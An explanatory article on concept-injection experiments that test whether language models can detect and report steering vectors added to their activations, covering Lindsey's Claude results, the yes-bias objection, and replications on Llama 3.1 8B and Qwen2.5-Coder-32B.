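# Injected-concept detection experiments on open-weight language models of different sizes

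## How the concept-injection test works

A concept-injection experiment tests whether a language model can report on its own internal state. Researchers add a pattern of numbers that represents a concept, such as "bread", to the numbers inside a running model, then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. The model usually answers no. Sometimes it answers yes, and in some of those cases it also names the concept. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the yes answers.

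Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devised the test in 2025. The full account is *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026); Anthropic published a web version in October 2025. He devised the test because conversation alone can't show whether a model's description of its inner life is true. A model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people describing what goes on in their heads, so it can produce a fluent description either way. Human introspection is also hard to study, and philosophers and psychologists don't agree on how to define it (*New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). With a model, however, an experimenter can plant a known "thought" and compare the model's report with it.

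### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier tokens, and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call the numbers computed inside the model its activations. Because each layer adds to the vector, anyone with access to the model's internals can add to it too, and the later layers will process the addition with the rest.

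Papers give the location of an injection as a layer number or as a percentage of the model's depth. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, layer 37 is at about 60% of the depth.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest token into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, so the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" (the yes/no logit difference) equals the natural logarithm of how many times more likely "yes" is than "no". Researchers can also use a technique called the logit lens, which applies the same conversion to the residual stream at a middle layer, to see which answer has the higher logit there.

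A program generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, and running the model again. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0 the program always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. Sampled answers can hide small changes in the probabilities. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel injected "cat" into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the probability of "yes" rose from 0.15% to 0.52%, but the sampled answer would still have been "no" almost every time.

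### The procedure, with "bread"

The experimenter first needs a vector for bread. Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records the residual stream at one chosen layer, on the last token before the answer starts. That recording reflects bread, but also everything that any such request would put there: the text is English, somebody has asked for something, an answer is due. So he makes the same recording for 100 other words (gondolas, vinegar, courage and so on), averages them, and subtracts the average:

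v = a(bread) − a(baseline)

Here *a* stands for the recorded activations, and what remains, *v*, is the steering vector for bread. Lindsey built 50 of these vectors, for words such as "dust" and "silver". When a vector is added strongly enough, the model starts mentioning its word, which is the evidence that the vector represents it. Lindsey concedes that a vector may carry other meanings too. Vectors can also be built in other ways. Lindsey built an "all caps" vector from a single pair of prompts, one of them in capitals. vgel compared many pairs of prompts, "Please talk about cat" against "Please talk about anything", and extracted the main direction in which the activations differed.

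Next comes the injection. At the chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the residual stream *h* with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the injection strength. With vectors of three numbers instead of thousands, if h is (2, −1, 0) and v is (1, 3, 0), then a strength of 2 gives (4, 5, 0). Lindsey injects at the same layer from which he took the recording. He starts just before the words "Trial 1" in the prompt and keeps going until the answer ends, so the vector is present both while the model reads the question and while it writes. He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

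Those strengths mean little outside his set-up because the length of *v* depends on the model, the layer and the recipe. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) first scales every vector to length 1, so that α alone sets the size of the push. If a raw bread vector had length 50, a strength of 2 would add a push of length 100 under Lindsey's method and of length 2 after scaling. vgel used a strength of 20, but we can't tell from the number alone whether that is a larger or smaller push than Lindsey's 2.

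In the prompt, the experimenter introduces themselves as an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the internals of models) who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind. They explain that half of the trials will contain an injected thought about a specific word and half will be controls. The experimenter supplies the model's reply, "Ok.", and then asks: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Most later experiments use this wording or something close to it.

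Finally, a second language model grades the answer. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4. To count as a success, an answer has to be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought, and name the right concept or something very close to it. The claim has to come before the concept or together with it. If the injected concept is bread, "I think I detect an injected thought about... bread?" passes, but an answer that opens with the word "bread" fails, whatever follows.

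The model must claim to detect an injection before it names the concept, because otherwise it could infer the injection from its own output. Injecting a bread vector makes a model inclined to say "bread". Once it has said the word, it can see that bread has nothing to do with the conversation and conclude that somebody has tampered with it. A stranger reading the transcript could make the same inference. In one of Lindsey's examples, after an injection of "amphitheaters" at a late layer, the model denied noticing anything, described its mental state as its typical amphitheaters, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes.

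Researchers are less impressed when a model names the concept than when it notices that one has been injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of how open models do the task, points out that if someone adds a bread direction near the end of the model, the output "bread" is no surprise. But to answer yes or no correctly, the model also has to detect whether its internal state fits the rest of the context.

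### Counting the answers

Four measures recur in nearly all the experiments:

- The detection rate is the share of injected trials in which the model says it notices an injected thought.
- The false positive rate is the share of control trials, with no injection, in which it says the same.
- Identification means naming the concept that the experimenter injected.
- The detect-and-name rate is the share of injected trials in which the model first reports an injection and then names the right concept. Several papers call this the introspection rate.

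A detection rate means nothing by itself. The counts below are invented, with 50 injected and 50 control trials for each model.

| Invented model | Injected trials: "yes" | Injected trials: "yes", then the right concept | Control trials: "yes" | Detection rate | Detect-and-name rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 21 | 40% | 20% | 42% |
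| C | 4 | 3 | 0 | 8% | 6% | 0% |

Models A and B look identical on injected trials, but B says yes about as often when nothing has been injected, so its yes answers are not evidence of detection. Its detect-and-name rate isn't evidence either, because a model that habitually says yes, under a vector that pushes it towards "bread", will say "yes, bread" fairly often without detecting anything. Model C does better than B despite its much lower score, but not conclusively. If its four yes answers had fallen at random among the 100 trials, all four would have been on injected trials about 6% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* accordingly credits a model with the ability only where the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate.

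Detection rates also depend on which answers are included in the total. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, exclude garbled and off-topic answers because they consider them uninformative. Lindsey counts incoherent answers as failures. At injection strengths where a model often gives incoherent answers, the same transcripts would give a higher detection rate under Lederman and Mahowald's rule than under Lindsey's.

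### What Lindsey found in Claude

Lindsey tested nine Claude models that Anthropic had released, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. The two newest large models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best. At the best layer and injection strength, they noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. None of the released models claimed to notice a thought in 100 control trials, so the actual false positive rate could be up to about 3%, still far below 20%. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength and reported the best combination, which tends to overstate the detection rate somewhat.

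In Opus 4.1, the success rate peaked when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way up the model's layers, and injection strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Most other models also peaked in their upper half, though often less sharply. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best, but every category of word tested worked some of the time. Random vectors, which don't represent any concept, needed a higher injection strength, and even then Opus 4.1 detected only 9 out of 100.

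At low strengths, the most common failure is that the model doesn't detect the injection, and some concepts go undetected even at strengths where others are detected. In other cases the model denies the injection, but the concept appears in the denial. With "ocean" injected, one answer was, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominates the response and the model loses track of the question, which Lindsey calls "brain damage". With "vegetables" injected, one model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At even higher strengths, the output becomes garbled. The test therefore works only at strengths high enough for the model to detect the concept but low enough for it to stay coherent.

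When a model correctly detects and identifies an injected concept, the experiment can confirm only that part of its answer. Opus 4.1 also described the all-caps injection as overly intense and as standing out unnaturally, and Lindsey warns that such details may be made up.

The wording of the prompt matters too. When Lindsey dropped the explanation and only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers seemed to show awareness of the injected concept. Another variant tested whether the model was claiming detection just so it could mention the injected concept. It kept the explanation but invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate was 18%, so this motive seems unlikely.

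Opus 4 and 4.1 did well, but among the other seven models performance did not closely track capability. Post-training, which turns a base model that has only learned to predict text into an assistant, seems to matter a great deal. The base models that Lindsey tried had fairly high false positive rates, and none scored above zero once he subtracted false positives from correct answers. He also tested "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these claimed injected thoughts on many control trials. But the helpful-only versions of three older models (Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3) detected injections at rates well above their false positive rates, so a model's tendency to avoid talking about its inner states may conceal some ability.

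Training had not involved injected concepts. "The interesting thing is that this emerged without training," Lindsey said in Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. His simplest guess at a mechanism is some kind of anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from what would be expected in context. Such a detector must have developed for some other purpose, which he doesn't claim to know.

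### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description.
- **Internality:** the influence runs inside the model and not through text that the model has already written.
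- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally registers that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

The procedure covers the first three fairly directly, because the experimenter knows the right answer, controls whether the vector is present, and discards answers that mention the concept too early. The fourth is much harder to test. Lindsey gives the example of a model stimulated to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, it begins with the usual opening, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then supplies "love". The sentence is accurate, but the model did not register anything about its own state before the last word.

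The test asks a yes-or-no question first because a push towards "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey argues that a model that says yes under injection and no otherwise must therefore have represented something about its state, if only that it was unusual. He calls this indirect evidence and says he has not demonstrated the fourth condition. Injection might instead push a model towards "yes" whatever the question, although Lindsey found no rise in yeses when he injected the same vectors during 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

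### Why outsiders turned to open-weight models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this experiment on Claude, because customers can only send and receive text and can't read or change the residual stream. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and so can read and change its activations. vgel used an open-weight model for this reason, and commenters on the post soon pointed to replication work by Uzay Macar and Neev Parikh. Lederman and Mahowald later built on Parikh's code to run the test on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

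Besides replicating experiments, researchers with access to open weights can use the logit lens to look for signs of detection inside a model that denies an injection. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections in its sampled answers, but its residual stream contained clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Researchers can also disable parts of a model to see whether it still detects injections. If the developer has released snapshots from successive stages of training, they can find the stage at which the ability appears. Comparing models of very different sizes can help show whether small models have a weaker form of the ability or none.

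The drawback is that outside researchers can't inspect the models with the strongest evidence of the ability. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews the first year of this research, calls the results so far "fairly messy", and argues that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models. That doesn't show that the same factors explain Claude's 20%. Shiller concludes that it is now up to researchers with access to the closed models to demonstrate that theirs are different.

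## Llama 3.1 8B and the yes-bias objection

When an open-weight model says "yes" to a question about whether it detects an injected concept, the simplest alternative explanation is that injection makes it more likely to say "yes" to any question. Victor Godet, a physicist at the CNRS in Paris, tested this on a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and on smaller Qwen and Llama models in a November 2025 post, *Introspection or confusion?*

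His set-up was a simpler version of Lindsey's. He told the model in a system prompt that it was being tested for sensitivity to its internal activations, then asked in the user turn: "Do you detect an injected thought? Answer only by 'Yes' or 'No'." He built an all-caps vector as Lindsey had and added it at one layer, on the last token of the prompt. Mistral always answered no without the vector, but sometimes answered yes when he added it at high enough strength. Other vectors, including random ones, had a similar effect.

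After this apparent replication on a fairly small model, Godet kept the injection but changed the question to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", and Mistral sometimes said yes to that too. He plotted the yes/no logit difference for both questions while varying the injection strength, the layer, and both together. Both questions showed the same pattern each time. He found the same effect in models with only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

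### Why a bare "yes" proves so little

The false positive rate doesn't measure the yes-bias, because the bias appears only when a vector is injected. A model could say yes on 60% of injected trials and none of the control trials, an apparently excellent result, without detecting anything. To test for the bias, a researcher has to inject the vector while asking an unrelated yes-or-no question.

Lindsey ran that control on Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers. Godet doesn't think this settles the matter, because counting answers can miss a shift in the logits. The numbers below are invented, and the percentages include only "yes" and "no". The injection adds exactly 5 to the logit difference on both questions.

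| Question | Logit difference before | Chance of "yes" before | Logit difference after | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | 1.8% | +1 | 73% |
| Does 1+1=3? | −9 | 0.01% | −4 | 1.8% |

The injection had the same effect on both questions here, but the arithmetic question started further from the threshold for a yes. Counting only the answers would make the model appear to detect injections while still getting arithmetic right. The Mistral model Godet tested behaved this way at a strength of about 6, where it said yes to the detection question and no to the other. He therefore wants to see logit differences across many layers and strengths, and he complains that Anthropic listed its control questions without presenting the data from them.

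Godet attributes the bias to noise. He argues that a model's yes/no logit difference averages about zero across arbitrary contexts. When the model firmly answers "no" to a question, the difference starts far below zero, so almost any large disturbance will raise it. Later work, including *Introspection or entropy*, treats the bias as a loss of confidence. Noise should also weaken a correct "yes", whereas a push towards "yes" should not. Godet's control question calls for a "no", so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

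None of this rules out real detection. A model could have a yes-bias and also be able to detect injections, in which case the detection curve should rise further than the control curve. In Godet's Mistral plots it didn't. But those plots use one vector, and a reader who commented on *Introspection or confusion?* got mixed results on two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and 27B, with word vectors built the way Lindsey builds them. The two curves separated clearly for "sandwich" but mostly didn't for "water". With "logic" injected into the 27B model at strength 2, the detection curve moved towards yes while the control curve stayed below its starting level. The reader found more cases of separation in the 27B model, but no consistent pattern inside the models that would explain which concepts separate. These results are individual graphs, not rates over a fixed list of concepts, so they don't show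 how common separation is, but they do show that Godet's result for one vector in Mistral doesn't hold for every concept in every open model.

### The experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

In December 2025, three Harvard researchers, Ely Hahami, Lavik Jain and Ishaan Sinha, released a fuller study of a single small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The first version was titled *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*. A later version, *Detecting the Disturbance*, gives a very different account of the yes/no question.

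The first version used ten concepts. Five were concrete or at least easy to picture (dust, satellites, trumpets, origami, illusions), and the researchers built their vectors much as Lindsey did. The other five were more abstract (Fibonacci numbers, recursion, betrayal, appreciation, shutdown). For each of these, the researchers wrote 20 sentences expressing the concept and 20 expressing a contrast, then subtracted one set's average from the other's. For betrayal, one sentence was "My friend revealed my secret to everyone", and a contrasting sentence was "My friend kept my secret safe".

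They scaled every vector to length 1 and injected it at strengths of 4, 9 and 16. They injected at layers 9, 12, 15 and 18 of the model's 32, about 28% to 56% of its depth, which is shallower than the two-thirds point where Claude Opus 4.1 did best. They computed vectors from the activations either at the last token or averaged over the prompt, and injected them either during the answer alone or from "Trial 1" onwards. Each task had 480 conditions. They ran the model at temperature 0, so each condition has one fixed answer, which GPT-5-nano graded.

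Llama 3.1 8B detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time on Lindsey's prompt, the same rate as Opus 4 and 4.1. The researchers concluded that introspection is not exclusive to very large models.

The match is limited evidence because 20% at any single combination of settings is only two of the ten concepts, with one answer each. The best of the 48 combinations would also look good partly by luck. A yes-bias is a bigger problem because it could produce the whole result, with the vector supplying the word after "yes". None of the six tasks in the first version of the Llama study controlled for this bias with unrelated questions.

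With the injection unchanged, performance also collapsed when the researchers reworded the yes/no question or offered a list and asked "which of the following concepts is influencing your thoughts right now?" With the list, the model no longer had to come up with the word, which one would expect to help, but it had to reply with a single letter, and a vector that makes it say "trumpets" doesn't obviously make it say "B". The collapse is therefore what one would expect if much of the model's success at naming concepts without a list came from the vector forcing its word into the answer. It doesn't prove this, because small models are often bad at multiple choice for unrelated reasons.

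### How the later version changed the conclusion

The later version concludes that shifts in the logits entirely explain Llama's apparent success on the yes/no question. The same researchers repeat the argument in a follow-up on training small models, and the details are clearest there. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought at "SENTENCE 1" of the prompt. With the same injections, they also asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment and whether the Moon is made of green cheese. For each question they computed

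Δ = (logit of "yes" − logit of "no") with injection − (logit of "yes" − logit of "no") without it

The experiment covered eight layers, from the first almost to the last, and five injection strengths. In all 40 settings, Δ for the detection question was nearly equal to Δ for the control questions. The correlation was 0.999, but it would also have been perfect if the detection question had always shifted twice as far as the controls. The average gap between the two shifts was −0.006 logits, with a spread of 0.033. On this measure, Llama's shift toward "yes" did not depend on whether the question was about an injection or an unrelated subject.

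An appendix to the follow-up is inconsistent with the main text. It gives the same correlation and the same −0.006, but for other layers and much higher strengths, and treats −0.006 as the shift on the control question itself. It concludes that the model's yes answers reflect genuine sensitivity. That can't be right, because if the control question didn't shift and the detection question shifted in step with it along the diagonal, then neither shifted and there is no "yes" to explain. Only the main text's reading is coherent, although the mix-up is a reason not to rely on the third decimal place.

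The researchers also didn't rerun the original 20% test with a control added. The main text uses injection strengths from 1 to 5, while the first version used 4, 9 and 16, and the question is worded differently. The control therefore doesn't directly show that every earlier success was spurious. But it removes the reason to believe in them, because the researchers found a bias that can produce such successes and found no remaining effect after subtracting it.

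### Grading the strength of an injection

In a reply to another experimenter, Godet suggested that it would be better to ask the model for a fact about the injection that the injected content doesn't reveal, and to compare conditions in which the injection adds about the same amount of noise. He later tried this by asking models which sentence had received the vector, and the results made him much less sceptical than he had been at first.

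The most positive finding in the first version of the Llama study came from asking the model how strong an injection was. The prompt stated that the experimenter had injected a thought, so a bias toward answering "yes" could not raise the score. The model had to classify the injection as weak (1 to 5), moderate (5 to 10), strong (10 to 15) or very strong (15 and above). It was right up to about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

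The study used three strengths (4, 9 and 16), so "strong" was never the correct answer, and a model that always replied "moderate" would have scored 33%. That is the proper baseline, and it makes the result a little less impressive. The "up to 70%" figure also comes from the best setting, but it is still well above 33%.

The prompt gives strengths as numbers without any examples, so it gave Llama no reference for what a strength of 9 is like. Some part of the model may register how far its activations are from normal and pass this on to the answer. Alternatively, a heavier disturbance may simply make more extreme words likelier, so that the model drifts from "weak" towards "very strong" as Mistral drifted from "no" towards "yes". Four-way grading can't distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't meet Godet's requirement, since the noise level differs between the conditions. The obvious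 control is to ask an unrelated question with the same four options, such as how strong a cup of tea is, during the same injections. If those answers also shifted towards "very strong" at higher injection strengths, the 70% result would be very weak evidence that Llama detects injection strength.

The later version has a much better test. The researchers show the model two neutral sentences and inject the same vector into both, more strongly into one of them. They ask which sentence has the stronger injection, compare the logits for "1" and "2", then swap the strengths and ask again. A model that always prefers "1" gets exactly half right, and so does a model whose answer depends only on the total disturbance, because the total is the same both times. Llama got 83% right, where chance is 50%.

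To score 83%, the model has to use its activations, because the words of the prompt are identical before and after the swap. It also can't have derived the answer from its own garbled output, because it produces the answer first. The result largely meets Lindsey's criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality.

The effect appears only when the injection comes at an early layer, and results fall to chance at later layers. The researchers' explanation is that the model needs enough layers after the injection to use the signal. Attention, which copies information between tokens, has to carry the signal from the sentence to the place where the answer forms, and later layers have to turn it into a choice. After a late injection, too few layers remain, and the residual stream also partly recovers from the disturbance. This needn't conflict with Claude's results, which peak two thirds of the way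 through its layers, because Lindsey keeps injecting while the model answers, so his signal doesn't have to travel from an earlier sentence. The later version leaves simultaneous injections to future work.

Whether comparing strengths counts as introspection depends on how introspection is defined. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that everything a language model does is a computation over its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as positive is also computing over its own activations, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh et al. want evidence of a second process that monitors the ordinary computation, and they doubt that behaviour alone could provide it.

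Besides ordinary and injected trials, Singh and colleagues ran trials in which they left the activations unchanged but added instructions such as "You are obsessed with X" to the prompt. When Llama 3.1 70B could report only an injection or nothing, it detected some real injections with very few false alarms, but it also classified some of the manipulated prompts as injections. When they added manipulated text as a third option, its answers were near chance. They think the model may be responding to anything irregular in the text or the activations.

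If they are right, Llama 3.1 8B could be comparing how odd two sentences look after processing, without representing the oddness as a fact about itself. That seems the simplest explanation for the 83%. It is still more than a yes-bias, because the model has information about the size of an internal disturbance and can use it when asked.

### What one 8B model can say about size

A solid positive result in an 8B model would refute the idea that only very large models can do the task. The first version of the study based this argument on the 20% result, but the control questions have since weakened that evidence. The strength comparison can support the argument better, though only for the narrower ability it measures.

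A negative result from one model can't show a trend with size, and Llama 3.1 8B also differs from Claude in its training data and post-training. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the yes-bias may not arise in models with enough capacity, since Lindsey didn't find it in Opus 4 and 4.1. That is a guess based on two model families measured in different ways. Lindsey counted answers, while Hahami and colleagues measured logits. Godet says his own experiments have no bearing on larger models.

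The follow-up also compares the 8B model with other sizes. At their best settings, Llama 3B and 8B both compared injection strengths with 100% accuracy, while Llama 1B never exceeded 49.9%, which suggests that 8B is comfortably large enough. The averages over all settings are harder to interpret. They were 30% for the 1B model, 42% for the 3B and 44% for the 8B, all below the 50% that a model would get by ignoring the injections. Either the models often picked the weaker injection, which would itself require some sensitivity to strength, or something in the scoring lowered the averages. Until this is resolved, the 100% result shows that an 8B model can compare strengths under favourable conditions, but it is little evidence of how often the model would do so under others.

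## Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and detection that shows only in probabilities

In Llama 3.1 8B, injection raised the probability of "yes" equally on every question. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model that Alibaba trained mainly for programming, injection raised it far more on the question about injected thoughts than on most other questions, though often not enough to change the answer. Theia Vogel (vgel) reported this in a blog post in December 2025, then joined the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University. With Martin Vanek, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, Vogel expanded the post into the paper *Latent Introspection*, released in February 2026. The team revised it in November, adding prompts and controls and explaining more clearly how much remains uncertain.

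### Switching the vector off before asking

The experiment relies on how a model uses earlier text. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value from every token's vector. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Programs store the keys and values in a key-value cache so that they don't have to recompute them for each new token.

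The procedure has four steps:

1. The program feeds the model a first message describing the experiment, and a fixed reply that contains only a pair of curly brackets. Meanwhile it adds the steering vector at layers 21 to 42, about a third to two thirds of the model's depth.
2. It switches the vector off and keeps the cache.
3. It adds a second message, which asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and the beginning of an answer, "The answer is".
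4. It reads off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next token, and compares them with a run in which it never added the vector.

The words are the same in both runs, so any difference in the probabilities has to come from the keys and values that the model computed while the vector was on.

This setup excludes two explanations that are hard to exclude in Lindsey's version, where the vector stays on while the model answers. The vector can't directly affect the answer, because it is off by then. The answer also can't be based on strange text the model has already written about cats, because the model hasn't written anything. The model can't reason in words before answering either, because the program reads only one token.

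A yes-bias is still possible, because altered keys and values could raise "yes" on any question, so this design needs control questions too.

The prompt tells Qwen that half the trials are controls, but then that a concept has been injected into this message and the next. A model that relied on the second statement would answer "yes" every time. Without an injection, Qwen gives "yes" a probability of 0.2%.

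### From 0.3% to 39.9%

In the blog experiment, injecting "cat" barely raised the probability of "yes", and injecting "bread" raised it even less. vgel then added a document to the first message. It contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a summary of a post in which Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, argued that attention gives a model access to its earlier internal states. With this document, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 53% for "cat" and to 20% for "bread".

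The paper repeats the comparison with nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music) and ten versions of each vector. The document raises the average probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% when a concept is injected (the sensitivity), but only from 0.2% to 0.8% when none is (the false positive rate).

These figures are average probabilities rather than counts of answers. At temperature 0, the model still answers "no" every time, even when a concept raises the probability of "yes" to 40%. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues explain that they chose the nine concepts from a longer list partly because the model detected them well, so the 39.9% is probably higher than it would be for arbitrary words.

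It is less clear why the document helps. Besides informing the model, it makes the first message much longer, and the program adds the vector at every token of that message, so the injection alters many more keys and values. vgel tested the effect of length by replacing the document with the same number of tokens of lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. The probability of "Yes" reached only 4.2%, and vgel concluded that length was not the whole explanation. But the probabilities are misleading here. The last column below converts the blog's figures for "cat" into shifts in the yes/no logit difference.

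| Added to the first message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected | Shift in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| Document on introspection | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| The same, with a false statement of where the injection is | 3.30% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Filler | 0.020% | 4.20% | 5.4 |

The filler produced as large a shift as the document, but the probability started much lower and so ended lower. For "cat", the extra length could therefore account for the whole increase in the shift, and the document's content may mainly bring the model closer to the point where a shift becomes visible.

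The larger experiment doesn't settle whether the document's content matters. For nine concepts, vgel and colleagues report a rise from 0.8% to 4.8% with filler, a log-odds shift of only 1.8, compared with 4.4 with the document. That would mean the content matters a great deal. But the blog reported a starting point of 0.02% for filler with an almost identical prompt, and the starting point can't depend on the concept because it is measured without injection. Starting from 0.02%, the shift would be about 5.5. The two starting points are hard to reconcile, and the answer depends on which is right.

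### Is it only a push towards "yes"?

vgel used the same sort of control as Lindsey, with 16 questions whose answer is clearly no. With "cat" injected and the document in place, the average probability of "yes" went from 0.001% to 0.005%. That looks like nothing, but it is a fivefold increase, or roughly 1.6 logits. (With figures rounded this heavily, it could be anything from about 1.1 to 2.4.) So this model does have a yes-bias, though a much smaller one than the shift of 5.0 on the detection question.

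Questions that start near 50% make a better control, because even a modest push toward "yes" would noticeably change the probability. The paper includes six questions without a settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. A general push of 4.4 logits would raise "yes" on such a question from 50% to about 99%. With the accurate description of the experiment, the average probability of "yes" moved by at most 8 percentage points. This is good evidence against a general yes-bias as the main explanation, although shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

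The results for four other questions are less reassuring. The correct answer to each is no, but they often mislead the model, like the question of whether snakes have eyelids. Injection shifted the model's answer probabilities on these questions by up to 25.8 points. With several of the documents, the shift was larger than on the detection question, but with the document on introspection, the detection question shifted more, by 39.1 points. Injection seems to affect questions on which the model is unsure, and a model may well be unsure about its own internals.

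Kulveit and colleagues also replaced each concept vector with a random one of the same length. Random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. In Godet's Mistral experiment, by contrast, random vectors had worked about as well as meaningful ones. Vector length alone therefore can't explain the increase in Qwen, but a meaningful vector could still disrupt later layers more than a random one of equal length, since those layers have learned to respond to meaningful directions.

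The improved controls overturned one of the blog's results. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. In one test, vgel had a misaligned version of Qwen process the first turn and the original model answer. In another, vgel injected a vector for the difference between the two versions. The probability of "yes" rose to about 5% or 6%, while answers to the always-no questions barely changed, and vgel concluded that the model could detect both interventions. In the revised paper, answers to questions without a settled answer shifted by 11.9 points after the swap and 16.6 after the vector injection, while answers to the detection question shifted by only 0.8 and 2.0. The team no longer counts this as detection.

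### False and poetic descriptions

If the document helps by telling the model how to look at its earlier states, false information should help less. A test in the blog seemed to confirm this. When vgel falsely told the model that the injection covered only the space between the curly brackets, the probability of "yes" for "cat" fell from 53% to 22%.

The paper tests the idea much more thoroughly, using all 24 combinations of four descriptions of the experiment and six choices of document. The first description is accurate. The second includes the false claim that the researcher has retrained the model's weights. The third is vague and includes the question "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" The fourth is poetic and includes a question about whether anything is echoing or reverberating. The model receives either no document or one of five: the one on introspection,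 filler, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about balcony gardening, or a history of introspection in human psychology.

The team scores each combination by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's probability of answering "yes" when a concept is injected and its probability of answering "no" when none is. Chance is 50%. The accurate description scores between 42% and 70%, and the false one does about as well. The vague question scores between 68% and 84%, and scores highest with lorem ipsum.

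So the model doesn't need a true account of what the researchers did, and it apparently can't tell an injected vector from the retraining described in the false account. That weakens the idea that the model learns how to introspect from the document. With the accurate question and the poetic text, injection even lowers the probability of "yes", from 47% to 30%. Neither a general push towards "yes" nor a model detecting and reporting the injection would explain that drop.

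The higher score on the vague question is also less impressive because the question is easier. If the injection makes the model's representation of cats unusually active, a concept is salient, and "yes" is true whether or not the model has any information about tampering. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the concept itself could produce this answer.

They suggest that post-training may have taught the model to deny having inner states. If so, mentioning researchers who manipulate its internals would trigger the denial, a sufficiently convincing document could overcome it, and vague, poetic questions might never trigger it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* similarly argues that these prompts reveal a capacity that the default question misses. The other suggestion is that "what is prominent now" may be easier for the model to represent than "what did someone do to my activations".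 The experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Which of nine concepts?

When the team let Qwen name the injected concept freely, it failed and tended to give generic answers. vgel had already tried starting Qwen's answer with "the injected thought seems to be". The probability of "cat" reached about 0.5% at its best layer. The probabilities that rose most were for words from the prompt, such as "inject", "concept" and "thought".

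The researchers gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked for a number. They shuffled the list five times per trial. They then took the probabilities of the digits, usually at layer 62, removed "no injection" and rescaled the rest. The vector is off by this time, and a lingering tendency to output a concept word such as "love" doesn't by itself make the model output that concept's number.

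They summarise the results as mutual information, which measures how much the readout reveals about the injected concept:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Here *X* is the injected concept, *Y* is the concept the readout picks, and the sum runs over all pairs. The fraction compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if *X* and *Y* were unrelated. If they are unrelated, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the total is 0 bits. If the readout is always right, the total is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If it always picks the right group of three concepts but chooses at random within that group, the total is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

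| Condition | Mutual information | Share of the maximum | Like narrowing nine concepts to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description, no document | 0.61 bits | 19% | 5.9 |
| Accurate description, document on introspection | 1.05 bits | 33% | 4.3 |
| Best prompt in the first version of the paper | 1.36 bits | 43% | 3.5 |
| Best prompt in the revised version | 1.66 bits | 52% | 2.8 |

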